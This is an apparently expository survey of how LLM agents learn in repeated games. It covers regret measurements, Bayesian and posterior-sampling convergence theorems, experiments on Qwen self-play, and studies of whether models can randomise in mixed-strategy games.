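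The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In Chicken, low regret is consistent with A always swerving, with B always swerving, and with the mediator's mixture. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that having several possible equilibria is a main reason teams of LLM agents are unstable. One agent may divide a task into parts while another expects everybody to debate a full answer. Either convention works if all agents follow it, but small changes in the prompts can move the team from one to the other. The paper proves that regret can grow linearly if agents keep switching between conventions.

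Their remedy is to reward each agent for randomness in its choices, which makes it a quantal responder. If this reward is large enough compared with the agents' influence on each other, only one equilibrium remains. In Chicken, this happens whenever the agents' sensitivity to payoffs, λ, is below 4/3. The unique equilibrium can still be worse than what a mediator makes possible. At λ = 1, each driver swerves about 57% of the time and expects a payoff of 4.2, compared with 5 with a mediator.

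Xie and colleagues report that their method beat comparable ones on reasoning and planning tasks, by 4.3 percentage points on average when it only adjusted prompts and by 8.5 when it finetuned the models. These gains don't show that the agents reached the unique equilibrium. The condition for uniqueness can be too strict for LLMs, and Xie and colleagues use it mainly as a design guide.

Low regret also does not imply high payoffs. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which two players who always defect have no regret and earn 0.2 each. Two players who use tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, earn 0.6 each. But they have linear regret, like the two shops that always priced high, because regret holds the opponent's moves fixed. The paper proposes a measure that includes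 the opponent's reactions, under which tit for tat has sublinear regret. However, it is impossible in general to keep this stronger kind of regret low unless the strategies involved have limited memory.

### Regret in language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park, Liu and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of regret in LLM agents. They tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3 for comparison. In each round, the prompt listed the loss from every action in every past round, and the model gave a probability for each action. They told the model to use this history but not how, and they didn't mention regret. The main tests had two actions, with losses between 0 and 10 that were random or followed a linear or wave-like trend.

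The models also played repeated games against each other: six types of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 runs of each, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models never saw the payoff table. After each round, each model saw only what its own actions would have earned against the others' strategies.

Park and colleagues devised two tests to judge from a finite run whether regret grows more slowly than time. The first counts how often average regret fell from one round to the next and computes the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least that often. With 25 rounds there are 24 comparisons, and 18 or more falls would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The second fits a curve in which total regret grows like t^β, where β below 1 suggests sublinear growth.

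By these tests, the stronger models had sublinear regret in most of the sequences and in all types of game. Their regret was often lower than that of two classical algorithms, follow the regularised leader (here, multiplicative weights in different notation) and follow the perturbed leader, which adds a random number to each action's total loss before picking the best action. To keep the prompts short in runs of 500 rounds, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the total loss of each action. The table shows the fitted exponents.

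| Losses | GPT-4o | Regularised leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave-like trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With an exponent of 0.85, ten times as many rounds produce about seven times as much regret, compared with four times at 0.60. GPT-4o was therefore learning, but much more slowly than the algorithms on random losses. Two of its results were also statistically weak. The fitted exponent for the linear trend had a p-value of 0.5, and the count of falls for the wave had a p-value of 0.09.

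GPT-4 did fail on some simple sequences. It did well on strictly alternating losses like those in the advert example, because it detected the pattern and predicted the next round. Park and colleagues then made the pattern noisy. The bad action's loss was a random number between 9 and 10, the good action's loss shrank towards zero, and the two actions swapped roles every round. Neither test could rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, although an agent that tossed a coin every round would have had almost no regret.

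In another sequence, the losses depended on the model's own answer. The action to which it gave the higher probability had a loss of 10, and the other had a loss of 0. The best fixed action has an average loss of at most 5 per round, so an agent that always puts 70% on the action it favours has a regret of at least 2 per round. Only an agent that stays close to 50–50 can keep its regret low, as multiplicative weights does with a small learning rate. Again, neither test could rule out linear regret for the two models.

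Summaries could also hurt performance. In one sequence, the losses alternated for a while and then one action became permanently worse. GPT-4 did better than the best fixed action when it saw every round, but much worse than the classical algorithms when it saw only totals. Totals work well in stochastic bandits, but they hide any pattern over time.

### Why a text predictor might have low regret

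Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the successes. Suppose the training text contains many noisy observations of how good some options are, each followed by the best option. Their example is a log of a user's clicks on films, followed by the user's survey answer naming their favourite. A model that learns to predict the answer will give each option the probability that it is best given the observations, as Thompson sampling does. If the true values and the noise are Gaussian, this is also equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to each option's total and picking the option with the highest result. The model then behaves like follow the perturbed leader and has the same regret bound, even against an adversary.

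Park and colleagues checked this account by fitting the noise level to GPT-4's choices. The fitted model predicted GPT-4's behaviour well on sequences where GPT-4's regret was sublinear, but not on the others. So GPT-4 can act like a no-regret algorithm but doesn't do so reliably, and the regret bound applies only when it does.

### What a finite experiment can establish

No experiment can cover every sequence of payoffs. Two actions with payoffs of 0 or 1 give about 10¹⁵ possible sequences over 25 rounds. A model could follow multiplicative weights on all but one of these and lose every round on the other. Even on a single sequence, the first 500 rounds don't limit what can happen afterwards.

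An agent can also pass the two statistical tests over the rounds they cover even if its average regret never approaches zero. An average regret of 0.5 + 1/t after t rounds falls in every round, which passes the first test perfectly, but it never goes below 0.5. A total regret of 0.1t + √t grows linearly in the long run, but a curve fitted to the first 500 rounds will have an exponent between 0.55 and 0.85. GPT-4o's exponents on random losses are therefore compatible with an average regret that never approaches zero.

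The equilibrium theorem requires low regret only in the rounds actually played. If every player's regret over 500 recorded rounds averaged at most 0.1 per round, the recorded play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.1, even if the players would have higher regret against other opponents. Extending the result to opponents the agent hasn't met requires a proof about the agent's decision rule.

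The measurement has to use the full record of play, because averages can look like an equilibrium when the record isn't close to one. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two roads for 40 rounds. A road costs each driver 210 plus 10 for every driver on it, so in equilibrium nine drivers take each road and pay 300. When the agents saw the full transcript of past rounds, an average of almost exactly nine took each road, but in a typical round about 15 took one road and three took the other, so the average driver paid about 340. If each road is the crowded one equally often, a driver who never changes road pays only about 300, so the agents' regret was roughly 40 per round.

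A summarised history made the split more even, with about seven agents on the emptier road. Goodyear and colleagues also added a third route that is never worse than the other two, so in equilibrium all 18 agents take it. The table shows how many agents took it on average.

| Drivers | Number on the third route |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full transcript with payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, summary of own choices and regret | 17.7 |
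| Multiplicative weights | 13.9 |
| Human subjects in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |

These prompts showed the agent its regret, which was the gap between its payoff and the best one available in that round. An agent that always took the third route would have done better than both GPT-4o and multiplicative weights, so GPT-4o's lead over multiplicative weights doesn't show that it is the better learner.

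These results are about GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, July 2026) cites the 2024 experiments for its claim that off-the-shelf LLMs have linear regret against changing payoffs. Reasoning models may do better, especially if they can run code, because multiplicative weights takes only a few lines to program. The adaptive sequence would be a good first test for them, since pattern recognition doesn't help against it.

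### Training on regret

Park, Liu and colleagues also proposed a method, regret-loss, for training a network to have low regret. It generates many sequences of losses, computes the network's regret on each, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, with more emphasis on the sequences where regret is highest. It doesn't need examples of correct decisions. They proved that in a very simple network with one attention layer (the component that LLMs use to relate parts of their input to each other), the best possible weights implement a version of follow the regularised leader. Small networks trained this way had sublinear regret on both sequences that GPT-4 had failed on, although GPT-4 still had lower regret in the repeated games.

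These networks take numbers as input, and the method is harder to apply to a model that writes text. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, instead had an LLM play many runs, kept the runs with the lowest regret, and finetuned the model on its reasoning and choices in them. Repeating this several times improved decisions in three small open models and in GPT-4o mini, including on tasks with different numbers of rounds and actions. But a run can have low regret through luck, and imitating good runs on sampled tasks does not guarantee low regret on sequences outside the sample.

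Park and Ozdaglar extended the theory to swap regret. They showed that a one-layer network can implement the Blum–Mansour algorithm, and that the weights that do so are a stationary point of training on swap regret, meaning that small changes to them don't reduce the loss to first order. If agents with these weights played each other, their record of play would approach a correlated equilibrium. Training could stop at these weights, but the proof doesn't show that it reaches them.

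### Exploiting and steering a learner

A player who knows how its opponent learns can exploit that opponent. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other player best-responds. Any no-regret learner eventually best-responds to a leader who plays the same strategy in every round, so the leader can always get about this much. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a leader can get more from a mean-based learner, such as one using multiplicative weights. Mean-based learners almost always choose actions whose average payoff so far is close to the best. In their setting, a seller extracts everything that such a buyer would have gained from trade.

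Deng, Schneider and Sivan extended the analysis to ordinary games in 2019. Hartline's review gives an example of this kind, in which the leader chooses the row and the learner chooses the column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, but it can earn more by playing Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose total payoff rises to 50 while Middle's falls to −500. After 50 rounds of Down, Left's total is back to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle is the best response to Down, but its total is still −450 and doesn't catch up with Right's until the last round. The leader earns 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over all 1,000.

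The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. Its swap regret is large, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it 450. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with vanishing swap regret, as long as both payoff tables are known. This protection can take a long time to take effect, and games with private information require a stronger condition.

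An LLM agent is vulnerable to this strategy if it chooses by totals or averages over a long history. Park and colleagues found that LLMs often explain their choices in these terms. The leader also has to know the agent's approximate payoffs, and the agent's memory has to last from one phase to the next. A leader with access to the same model and a similar prompt could rehearse the strategy against a copy of the agent.

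The format of the history can also affect the agent's choice. After 500 rounds of Up and 100 of Down, the totals are −50 for Left, −400 for Middle and 0 for Right, so a model given only these totals would reasonably choose Right. If it is given the individual rounds, it could detect the leader's switch to Down and choose Middle. A developer can test for the weakness by giving the agent this history and asking for its next move.

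LLM agents that update their weights during play can be exploited in a cruder way. In Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi's *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two copies of a small Gemma model were trained by reinforcement learning as they played repeated games. One of them, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had updated five times, so its training rewarded it for changing how the opponent learned. The table shows average payoffs per round after training, with the shaper's payoff first.

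| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating and then gradually stopped. The opponent ended up with 0.10 per round, although it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. Ordinary low regret would have prevented this exploitation, because a no-regret learner can't fall so far below what a fixed action guarantees. But it doesn't prevent the kind of exploitation that Deng and colleagues describe.

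Steering can also help both players. In the stag hunt, the players do best if they hunt together, but hunting alone earns less than playing safe. Two ordinary learners usually settled on playing safe, but the shaper led its opponent to the better equilibrium in every run. The experiment used one small model whose weights changed between games, so it doesn't show whether anyone can steer an LLM agent that learns only from its prompt.

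## Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibrium

Unlike a no-regret learner, which needs no model of its opponent, a Bayesian learner best-responds to its current beliefs about the opponent's strategy. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that Bayesian learners eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. This result is more informative than the theorem about no-regret learners because it describes how the agents play from some round onwards, not only how often each outcome occurs overall.

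### From beliefs to equilibrium

Suppose both shops in the pricing game value a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Each shop thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival follows the unforgiving rule (price high until someone prices low, then price low forever) and an 80% chance that its rival tosses a coin every round to choose its price.

Against an unforgiving rival, pricing high forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while undercutting is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 13 in total after discounting. Against a coin-tosser, a low price is better by 1 in every round. Compared with always pricing low, a shop that prices high until its rival prices low therefore gains 17 if the rival is unforgiving and loses about 1.8 if it is a coin-tosser. Each shop gives these rivals probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the expected gain is 3.4, the expected loss is about 1.5, and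 pricing high until the rival prices low is the best response. This is the unforgiving rule, so both shops follow the rule to which their rival gave a 20% chance.

Each high price then doubles the odds in favour of the unforgiving rule. After ten rounds its probability is 99.6%, and each shop's forecast that its rival will price high next has risen from 60% to 99.8%, so the forecasts nearly match actual play. Players who best-respond to accurate forecasts are close to a Nash equilibrium, and here both shops price high forever.

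The crucial assumption, which game theorists call a grain of truth, is that each shop gave the rival's actual strategy some probability from the start. More generally, a player's beliefs must give positive probability to anything that has positive probability under the actual strategies.

If each shop instead gives the unforgiving rule only a 5% chance, testing for it is no longer worth the cost, so both shops price low in every round. Neither had considered a rival that always prices low. The first low price rules out the unforgiving rule, and from then on each shop forecasts a 50% chance of a high price in every round, even though its rival keeps pricing low. Low prices are an equilibrium of this game, but in other games such errors can permanently keep play away from equilibrium.

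Even with a grain of truth, the equilibrium is only approximate. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) shows that play may stay far from every exact equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Nachbar's objection and Norman's reply

Considering a wide range of strategies does not guarantee a player a grain of truth, because no belief can cover every strategy. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent that prices high whenever the rule gives a high price a chance of 50% or less, and prices low otherwise. Against this opponent, the rule never gives the actual price more than a 50% chance.

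*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) therefore considers players whose beliefs cover a limited set of strategies, such as all those that depend only on the last ten rounds. The set must treat both players alike and must not depend on the payoffs, since otherwise the choice of set could presuppose the equilibrium. Nachbar wanted players to learn to predict any opponent in the set, and each player to have a best response that is also in the set.

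He proved that no beliefs achieve both if the players are impatient enough and neither has a dominant action (one that is never worse than the alternatives). In many games, including matching pennies, the conflict arises no matter how patient the players are. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later generalised the theorem. The theorem does not apply to the pricing game because a low price is dominant there.

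Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, illustrates the conflict with a game in which two players each pick heads or tails. They earn nothing if they match. If they differ, both earn 2 when player 1 picks heads and 1 when player 1 picks tails. Suppose player 1 always picks heads. Because the set treats the players alike, it also contains an opponent that always picks heads, and against this opponent neither player ever earns anything. If player 1 can learn to predict this opponent, it will want to switch to tails, so "always heads" is not a best response to every opponent that player 1 must be able to learn to predict. Every other strategy in the set has a similar "evil twin".

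Norman replies that the evil twin also earns nothing, so no optimising player would behave like this. Players need to predict only the play that optimising players produce. He proves that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if players have this weaker ability and choose approximate best responses. Suitable beliefs exist in coordination games like this one.

The conflict remains in a class of games that Norman calls MM\*. To see whether a game belongs to it, one compares two payoffs for each player:

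- the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold the player, if the opponent may randomise and the player best-responds
- the most the player can get by openly committing to one action, if the opponent best-responds to it

A game is in MM\* if, for both players, the commitment payoff is lower than the payoff the opponent can hold them to. In Norman's coordination game, player 1 gets 2 by committing to heads, while an opponent can hold it to 2/3, so the game is outside MM\*. Matching pennies, where one player wins 1 from the other, is in MM\*, because a player who commits to heads loses 1 every round, while the opponent can hold the player only to 0. In that game the twin profits from the harm it does, and optimisation doesn't rule the twin out. Norman proves that the conflict remains for MM\* games, at least when players are impatient. The next section covers games with only mixed equilibria,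 such as matching pennies.

### Replacing best responses with samples

Kang adapts this theory to LLM agents by treating them as posterior samplers, which best-respond to one strategy drawn at random from their current beliefs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from responding to a single draw instead of the whole range of beliefs is at most

$$D=1-\sum_{g}p(g)^2,$$

where p(g) is the probability of strategy g. This is the chance that two independent draws differ. With two strategies at 90% and 10%, the loss is at most 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is at most 0.02. Sampling therefore costs little once the agent is nearly sure of its opponent.

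For two such agents to approach equilibrium, Kang assumes the following:

- The agents move at the same time, see all past moves, and play a game without end in which later payoffs count for less.
- The game is not in MM\*.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies that includes the one its opponent really uses.
- As play goes on, the agent becomes sure of the true strategy, or of others that leave it with the same payoffs whatever it does next.
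- The agent carries out the plan it has selected.

The proof first uses the grain-of-truth assumption to show that forecasts merge with actual play. It then shows that the loss from sampling vanishes, because the agent rarely draws a misleading strategy. Each agent therefore nearly best-responds to a nearly correct forecast.

The agents may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. The proof therefore constructs strategies that lead to almost the same play, but if one agent deviates, the others respond as that agent expected. These strategies form an equilibrium because no agent wanted to deviate given the responses it expected.

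Kang extends the theorem to agents that don't know their own payoffs and see only noisy private rewards. Each agent samples both a payoff table and an opponent strategy from its beliefs. Neither version of the theorem determines how many rounds convergence takes or which equilibrium the agents reach. In the pricing game, they could end up with permanently high or permanently low prices.

### Agents that look one round ahead

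An agent can also predict only its opponent's next move and choose the move with the highest payoff in that round. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) introduced a prompting method of this kind, called social chain-of-thought. In each round, the model first predicts the other player's move and then, in a separate prompt, chooses its own move given that prediction. According to Kang, this improved coordination in some repeated games. He also cites the paper's experiments, among others, as evidence that cooperation between LLMs can emerge but is fragile, because it depends on the opponent and on small changes to the prompt.

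Kang proves a weaker theorem for such agents. If all of them make a single definite prediction, and their underlying forecasts have a grain of truth, play eventually becomes a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Definite predictions make every agent's move a fixed function of the history, so the probability each agent's forecast gives to its opponent's actual move approaches 1. Once that probability exceeds one half, the agent predicts the move correctly and best-responds to it. The argument fails if opponents randomise, because no single prediction can be right every time. Kang also proves a version for agents that sample their prediction.

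In the pricing game, this theorem implies low prices, because the agent ignores how its current price affects later rounds. Only an agent that compares whole future plans has a reason to keep its price high.

### Five games with Qwen

Kang tested these predictions on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, playing against a copy of itself. He compared three decision rules. In the direct version, the model named its action with its reasoning switched off. In the predict-first version, it followed Akata and colleagues' prompt. In the sampling version, the model picked from a menu one strategy that its opponent might be following. Ordinary code then simulated the agent's possible strategies against that one and played the strategy with the highest total payoff.

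The games were:

- battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but prefer different options
- the prisoner's dilemma
- a promotions game, in which two brands can take turns to discount
- the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper can support a recipient who may work or shirk
- a lemons game, in which a seller chooses the quality and a buyer decides whether to buy

Each setting had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on. The lenient score counts any round from 190 to 200 in which the actions fitted either a one-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The strict score counts only the cooperative path, and in that test the prompt told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. The table gives percentages in the order direct / predict-first / sampling.

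| Game | Lenient, payoffs known | Strict, payoffs known | Lenient, payoffs unknown | Strict, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15 / 72.7 |
| Promotions | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60 / 90.5 | 5 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
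| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10 / 5 / 75 |

The lenient score is easy to reach in self-play. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count in the prisoner's dilemma, and any pair of matching choices counts in battle of the sexes. Two copies of a model that always name the same letter therefore score 100% in both games without learning anything about each other.

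### What the model contributed

Sampling's success on the strict scores came mostly from the code, which chose every action. The model only had to name a strategy, and the prompt indicated which one to expect "strongly". A program that ignored the history and repeated the suggested name would have given the code the same input. Kang's software can also infer the strategy with a formula, without calling the model, and comparing the two modes would show what the model adds.

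When the payoffs were unknown, code also estimated them. It started from a set of candidate payoff tables spread evenly around the true payoffs, information the other two rules never had. The drop to between 73% and 79% is therefore weak evidence of how well Qwen itself handles unknown payoffs.

The other two rules were weak competitors. Qwen normally reasons before it answers, and the direct version prevented this. The predict-first prompt had the model compare its options for the current round, which always favours defection in the prisoner's dilemma. This explains the 0% in that game but not the failure in battle of the sexes, where matching the other player is already the best choice for the round. If both copies had predicted the path named in the prompt, matching would have put them on it, so the failure must have come from the predictions or the replies to them. A fairer test would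 let the model reason freely about the rest of the game without the planning code.

Self-play also makes the grain-of-truth condition easier to satisfy. Both copies use the same code to choose from strategies that the experimenter has listed, and their prompts point to the same equilibrium. Norman calls the grain of truth a weakened form of the coordination in beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires, and here the prompts supply much of that coordination. Two shops whose agents come from different developers would not share a list of strategies.

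Even in self-play, the assumption is not fully verified. Kang argues that an opponent that learns still follows one fixed strategy, because its learning rule maps every history to a move. That is correct, but the menu of candidate strategies must then include the opponent's whole learning rule. In his formal check, each menu has eight simple strategies, such as "cooperate until the other defects" or a repeating cycle, and the opponent plays one of them. The menus do not include the strategy of a sampling agent. Such an agent may behave like one of the eight once play has settled, but the theorem is supposed to explain why play settles.

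When an LLM makes its own forecasts without a menu, it gives almost every possible next move some probability, so it never completely rules out a finite history. But a grain of truth requires the whole endless sequence of moves to have a probability above zero. If the model always gives the correct next move a 99% chance, it gives 1,000 correct moves in a row a chance of about 0.004%, and this falls towards zero as the game continues. Its forecasts have to improve fast enough to keep the whole sequence's probability above zero.

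### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

Theory gives a reason to expect LLMs to update roughly like Bayesians. Suppose a network trains on many sequences, each produced by one hidden process drawn from a fixed mix. It can minimise its prediction error only by forecasting like a Bayesian whose prior is that mix. Kang cites work from 2021 onwards that develops this idea, including a 2025 proof by Wakayama and Suzuki that in-context learning is equivalent to Bayesian inference in such a setting.

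An LLM's prior comes from its training text, which may contain few opponents like the one it now faces. A low prior probability for the opponent's strategy delays learning but doesn't prevent it. If a strategy starts with a probability of one in a million and every round doubles its odds, it reaches even odds after 20 rounds.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the claim through a property that every Bayesian forecast must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If pₜ is the forecast probability of some later outcome after t observations, then

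$$E[p_{t+1}\mid\text{data so far}]=p_t,$$

where the average uses the forecaster's own probabilities. A Bayesian can't expect to change its forecast in a particular direction, because it would already have made the change. In the pricing example, the shop starts with a 60% forecast of a high price. A high price would raise the forecast to 66.7%, and a low one would reduce it to 50%. The average is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, as the property requires.

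In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that LLMs violated this property. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Kang nevertheless lists their paper among those finding that LLMs behave as Bayesian learners.

This undermines one way of justifying Kang's assumptions but not the theorem. His most general version requires only that the agents' forecasts become accurate along the actual path of play and that the agents respond to them nearly optimally. A non-Bayesian learner could do both. It is therefore more useful to ask an agent for its forecasts during a game and check whether they improve. Falck and colleagues' experiments also date from 2024 and use data whose order carries no information, while the order of moves in a repeated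 game usually matters.

### Limited memory, finite games and changing opponents

An LLM agent can read only as much history as fits in its prompt. That can be enough for a best response, since Kang shows that if an opponent's moves depend only on the last few rounds, some best response depends only on those rounds too. Learning is harder, because the agent loses evidence as old rounds drop out. Suppose an opponent prices high 60% of the time, and the agent is trying to tell whether the rate is 60% or 50%. Twelve high prices in 20 rounds favour the correct hypothesis by only 1.5 to 1. If the agent started with even odds and chooses each hypothesis with the probability it now assigns to it, it would pick the wrong one 40% of the time. With 300 high prices in 500 rounds, the odds are more than 20,000 to 1 in favour of the correct hypothesis.

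A limit on the opponent's memory can help in theory. One of Norman's positive results allows players to start with a uniform prior in a coordination game, but only if they know a bound on how many past rounds their opponent's strategy depends on. Without such a bound, an opponent could always do something new later. An LLM's context window provides one if the agent has no other memory, but it is too loose to be useful. Two players with two actions each can produce more than a million different ten-round histories, and a strategy can respond differently to each.

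The theorems also concern games without a last round. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that in long but finite games, Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not imply play close to a Nash equilibrium. A contract with a known end date is such a game. If the two shops in the pricing game know which round is the last, the only equilibrium outcome is low prices in every round, however long the game. Kang's design includes a comparison with fixed-length games, but his results sections give no scores for it.

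Opponents may also change during a game, for example when a developer replaces the model behind an agent. This change doesn't follow from the history of play, so the opponent's old strategy doesn't describe its new behaviour. A Bayesian learner that is already confident about its opponent's strategy adjusts slowly. Suppose a shop starts with even odds on whether its rival prices high 90% of the time or 20% of the time. After the shop has seen 90 high prices in 100 rounds, the rival switches from the first type to the second. The shop then needs about 84 more rounds before it again considers the two types equally likely. If a learner considers only strategies that never randomise, a single unexpected move permanently rules out a strategy, even if the opponent later returns to it.

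Kang's prompt partly guards against this with a note that the opponent's strategy may have changed and an instruction to give recent rounds more weight. That is sensible for a real market, but in the theorem the opponent's strategy is fixed and a Bayesian doesn't discount older evidence. An agent that always discounts old rounds never becomes fully certain when the evidence is noisy, so some of the loss from sampling remains however long the game lasts.

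## Mixed strategies and independent randomisation

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. To play such an equilibrium, a language model has to work out the right probabilities, decide to randomise, and then produce choices with those probabilities. Its choices must also be independent of its opponent's, which is hard to guarantee when the opponent is a copy of the same model.

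### Why the opponent's payoffs determine the mix

In 2001, the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested people on a lopsided version of the game. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row plays Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then expects 40p + 80(1 − p) from Left and 80p + 40(1 − p) from Right. If one of these were larger, Column would always choose it, and Row could exploit that. They are equal only at p = 1/2. Now suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom when

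$$320q+40(1-q)=40q+80(1-q),$$

which gives q = 1/8. So in equilibrium Row mixes half and half, and Column plays Left one time in eight. Row earns 75 on average and Column earns 60.

Each player's equilibrium mix depends only on the other player's payoffs. If the prize were 80 instead of 320, Row would still mix half and half, and only Column's probability would change, to 1/2. Most people don't play this way, and 96% of Goeree and Holt's row players chose Top when the prize was 320.

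The right proportions are not enough if the opponent can predict each choice. If Row alternates between Top and Bottom, it plays each half the time, but Column can mismatch in every round, earning 80 while Row earns 40. Players' choices often follow such patterns. In their rock-paper-scissors experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed the payoffs so that in equilibrium a player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. In 63 of 126 model runs, and for 36 of 90 people, the next move depended on whether the player had just won, lost or tied.

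### Six models in the lopsided game

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open ones (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) on versions of this game. The prompt described a one-time game against another participant and didn't mention randomising. The payoff for Top and Left was two, four or eight times a base amount, and at eight times the payoffs had the same ratios as in the table.

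When they reasoned before answering, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at the largest prize, much like people. Playing as Column, Gemma and Haiku chose Left 15% and 17% of the time, close to the equilibrium figure of 12.5%. But an average near equilibrium doesn't show that a model mixes. In the version with the smallest prize, Gemma played as Row 1,440 times and always chose the action that the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first half the time, so Gemma chose each exactly 50% of the time, although anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice.

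Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. 45 gave the correct equilibrium mix, but all 48 then argued for a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

In a game played once, this isn't necessarily a mistake. If Column plays Left one time in eight, Row earns 75 on average from either Top or Bottom, so either is a best response. Row's only reason to mix is to stop Column from predicting its choice and gaining from it. That risk is greater for a language model than for a person, because an opponent can practise against a copy of the model.

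### Producing given probabilities

Foster also removed the game and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, ranging from 1% to 99%, and another letter otherwise. When the two letters had unequal probabilities, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more likely one after reasoning. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the stated probabilities would have produced about 166.

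Older models failed in the same way. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each probability. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better at its maximum temperature, the setting that controls how random each word choice is. When a model reasons before answering, randomness can change the wording of its reasoning without changing the conclusion.

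Seeing its past choices helps a model match the target proportions, but not choose unpredictably. In Foster's experiment, models that saw their earlier answers made ten choices in a row between two letters, with a target of 50% for each. Five of the six models got the proportion about right. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from fair coin tosses. But these five models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would usually win.

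Post-training is a likely cause of poor sampling. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had base models and their instruction-tuned versions simulate people answering surveys. In every family they could compare, the instruction-tuned model was worse at sampling, and the gap grew with each stage of post-training. Yet the same models could describe the distribution of answers accurately in a single reply.

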